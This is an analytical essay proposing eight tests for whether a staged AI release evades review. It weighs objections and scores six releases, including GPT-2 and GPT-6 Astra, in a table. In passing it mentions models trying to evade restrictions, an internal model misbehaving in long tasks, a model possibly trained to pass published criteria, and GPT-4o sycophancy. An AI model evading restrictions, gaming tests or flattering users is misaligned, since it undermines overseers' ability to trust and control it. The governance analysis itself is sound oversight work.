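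### Eight tests for a staged AI release

These tests assume that some reviewing body has the power to refuse.

1. The developer writes the plan before the first stage and names the intended end, including the widest access and the weakest safeguards it expects to reach. Otherwise it can present each expansion as a new idea, as the pipeline company did, perhaps honestly. It can change the plan later, but the reviewers will see the change.

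2. The reviewing body has seen the whole plan before it approves any part. Adding up effects one stage at a time isn't quite the same. Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* explains that in Britain, assessing two developments' cumulative effects is generally a narrower exercise than assessing them as a single project, since two schemes may only be large enough to require an assessment when taken together. The same goes for a series of minor new features.

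3. Each expansion needs a new yes, and silence means no. If silence means yes, the developer benefits whenever the reviewers are busy or badly informed. OpenAI's worry that its advisory group could "filibuster" is legitimate, but a deadline can deal with it. If the reviewers haven't decided in time, the question goes to the full board, and the model stays where it is.

4. The developer and the reviewers agree beforehand which findings would stop the release. Once customers are waiting, people can explain away almost any result. A stopping rule might be that outside testers get past the safeguards in less than ten hours, or that the model tries to evade a restriction in more than one session in 10,000.

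5. The stage is long and varied enough to produce those findings. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent clean uses. If the worry is misuse, the stage also needs people who are trying to misuse the model. Since a developer can hardly invite criminals, it would have to hire attackers.

6. The developer can roll the stage back. It should have rehearsed this and decided who can order it. If a stage can't be undone, as with published weights, the reviewers should demand as much evidence as they would for a final decision, because it is one.

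7. The reviewers count the risk from before the first stage. Otherwise the last step will tend to look small, as it did with GPT-2.

8. Words such as "preview", "pilot" or "test" change no duty. Otherwise a developer could reduce its own duties by choosing a modest label.

The tests about how long a stage lasts and which findings would stop it mostly concern whether the developer can learn anything from staging. A plan that fails them can simply be a poor experiment. Evasion depends more on whether the reviewers saw the whole plan, had to approve each expansion and counted the total risk. If none of these is true, the release has probably escaped the review it would have had if done all at once.

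### Why the tests ignore motives

None of the tests requires showing that a developer meant to avoid review, partly because outsiders can rarely prove intent. Even sworn testimony did not prove it in the argument over GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders have a better chance of finding out whether and when a committee approved a step.

This approach would be right even if motives were easy to read, because a model that reaches the public without proper review is equally dangerous whether the managers avoided the review deliberately or forgot it. The judges in the pipeline case took this view when they disregarded what the company had known at the start. A developer accused of evasion can also clear itself under these tests by producing documents, which is easier than proving that it had good intentions, something it can never fully do.

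Motives still matter for other purposes. A board deciding whether to keep its chief executive should care a great deal whether a false assurance was a lie or a mistake, but it shouldn't have to settle that question before it stops the next stage of the release.

### Objections

The first complaint is that criteria fixed in advance miss surprises. In April 2025, OpenAI could have written careful stopping rules for GPT-4o and still left out sycophancy, because it had no launch test for sycophancy. Developers can also train a model specifically to meet published criteria. This may be why Astra had a perfect record on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack but did poorly in the British institute's simulation.

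This is a good reason not to rely on a list of criteria alone, but the list is still useful. Crossing any criterion should stop the release, and reviewers should still be able to refuse a release that crosses none because an expert tester has a bad feeling about it. Refusing on that basis would have been the right decision on GPT-4o.

Delay is a more serious problem. If a plan has eight expansions and each review takes two weeks, the reviews add 16 weeks. During that time, ordinary users lack a useful product and defenders lack a tool that attackers may soon have. Each week probably mattered to somebody, because Project Glasswing's members were finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

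The European distinction between principal and implementing decisions could save time. A committee could approve access for up to 200 vetted security firms under stated safeguards, and the developer could then add firms up to that number without asking again. Only a step beyond those limits would count as an expansion. If two such approvals covered the whole plan, the reviews would take four weeks instead of 16. The limits would have to be specific, though, because a committee that approved "all suitable customers" would give up its veto.

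Emergencies may justify going faster still. In the Belgian case, the Court accepted that a threat to the electricity supply could excuse a government from doing an assessment if the government showed that the threat was reasonably probable and the project urgent enough. The government would also have to consider another form of assessment and tell the public and the European Commission what it was doing. A developer that wants to rush a cyber tool to hospitals could meet similar conditions in a few days.

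A captured reviewer can pass every test. Management could appoint a friendly committee, show it the whole plan, and receive eight prompt approvals. NEPA has a similar weakness, since an agency can follow the procedure and still approve a harmful project. The tests make capture easier to notice, because a committee that has to put its reasons and stopping rules in writing leaves a record that an outside assessor or a court can criticise. But they can't make the committee refuse approval. Whether it will refuse depends more on who appoints its members and whether those members have ever refused approval before.

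### Six releases compared

The table applies the tests to what is publicly known about six releases. "Not public" means the public record lacks the information needed to apply a test, which isn't evidence that the developer failed it.

| Test | GPT-2 | Bing test in India | OpenAI's long-running internal model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and end written before the first stage | No, announced three months later | Not public | Not public | In part: wider release to wait for safeguards | Not public | In part: steps listed, final extent unclear |
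| Reviewing body saw the whole | Not public | Reportedly not | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| New yes for each expansion | Yes, from OpenAI itself | Reportedly not | Access restored after fixes; approver not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Stopping findings fixed beforehand | Only vaguely | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | None published for the cyber track |
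| Stage long and varied enough | In part: private use invisible | Long enough to expose a flaw | Yes, for misbehaviour in long tasks | Not for misuse by strangers | Not for misuse by strangers | No, days for the general version |
| Rollback possible | No | Yes | Yes, except for what it had posted | Yes, except for flaws already found | Yes | Yes, except for attacks already made |
| Risk counted from the start | In part | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
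| Label changed no duty | Yes | Not public | Not public | Yes, the preview had a system card | Not public | Yes, rated Critical before launch |

Outsiders can't confirm in any of the six cases that a reviewing body saw the whole plan before the first stage. Reporting suggests that the joint board hadn't cleared even the first step in India, which makes that case the closest of the six to evasion in effect, whatever Microsoft intended. The record contains almost no information about who was in charge in the internal model's case. Mythos Preview looks like a real restricted stage, though it couldn't provide the evidence needed for the public release that followed. The government asked for the restriction on GPT-5.6, so the preview was hardly a way to avoid scrutiny. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra are harder to judge.

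GPT-2 does badly on several tests, and someone who simply counted failures might call its release evasion.

That would be a mistake, because OpenAI said from the start that it was holding back a larger model, so critics could argue about the whole release from the first day. Each smaller model was useful by itself, and publishing one didn't commit OpenAI to publishing the next, so GPT-2 would have done fairly well under the old American tests. It was an honest staged plan with weak gates. Because OpenAI couldn't take back a model once it was published, it should have had more evidence for each decision, particularly in August, when the findings were discouraging, but this didn't hide the size of what it was doing.

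Astra is close to the reverse, with much stronger safeguards but a less visible plan. OpenAI measured the model's most dangerous abilities and rated them Critical before customers got even the restricted version, whereas the pipeline company with the compressors got its limited version through review first. OpenAI's sequence is strong evidence against the idea that it used the restricted release to slip the full model past its reviewers. The restricted version would also have been worth selling even if OpenAI had never widened access to advanced cyber work, so reviewing it separately seems reasonable.

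The cyber track is more doubtful. The planned move from testers to defenders and the November launch of GPT-6 Cyber came close together, and both gave more people access to the same kind of ability. The pipeline judges would probably have called these steps connected. If the September approval covered all the steps, OpenAI had a staged plan but has not published it. If it covered only the first testers, each later group needed a new approval that took the earlier groups into account.

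The public record doesn't show whether the cyber track was a staged plan or piecemeal evasion. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a dated approval that shows who gave it, which groups of users it covered and what would have stopped the next step. None of these details would help an attacker.
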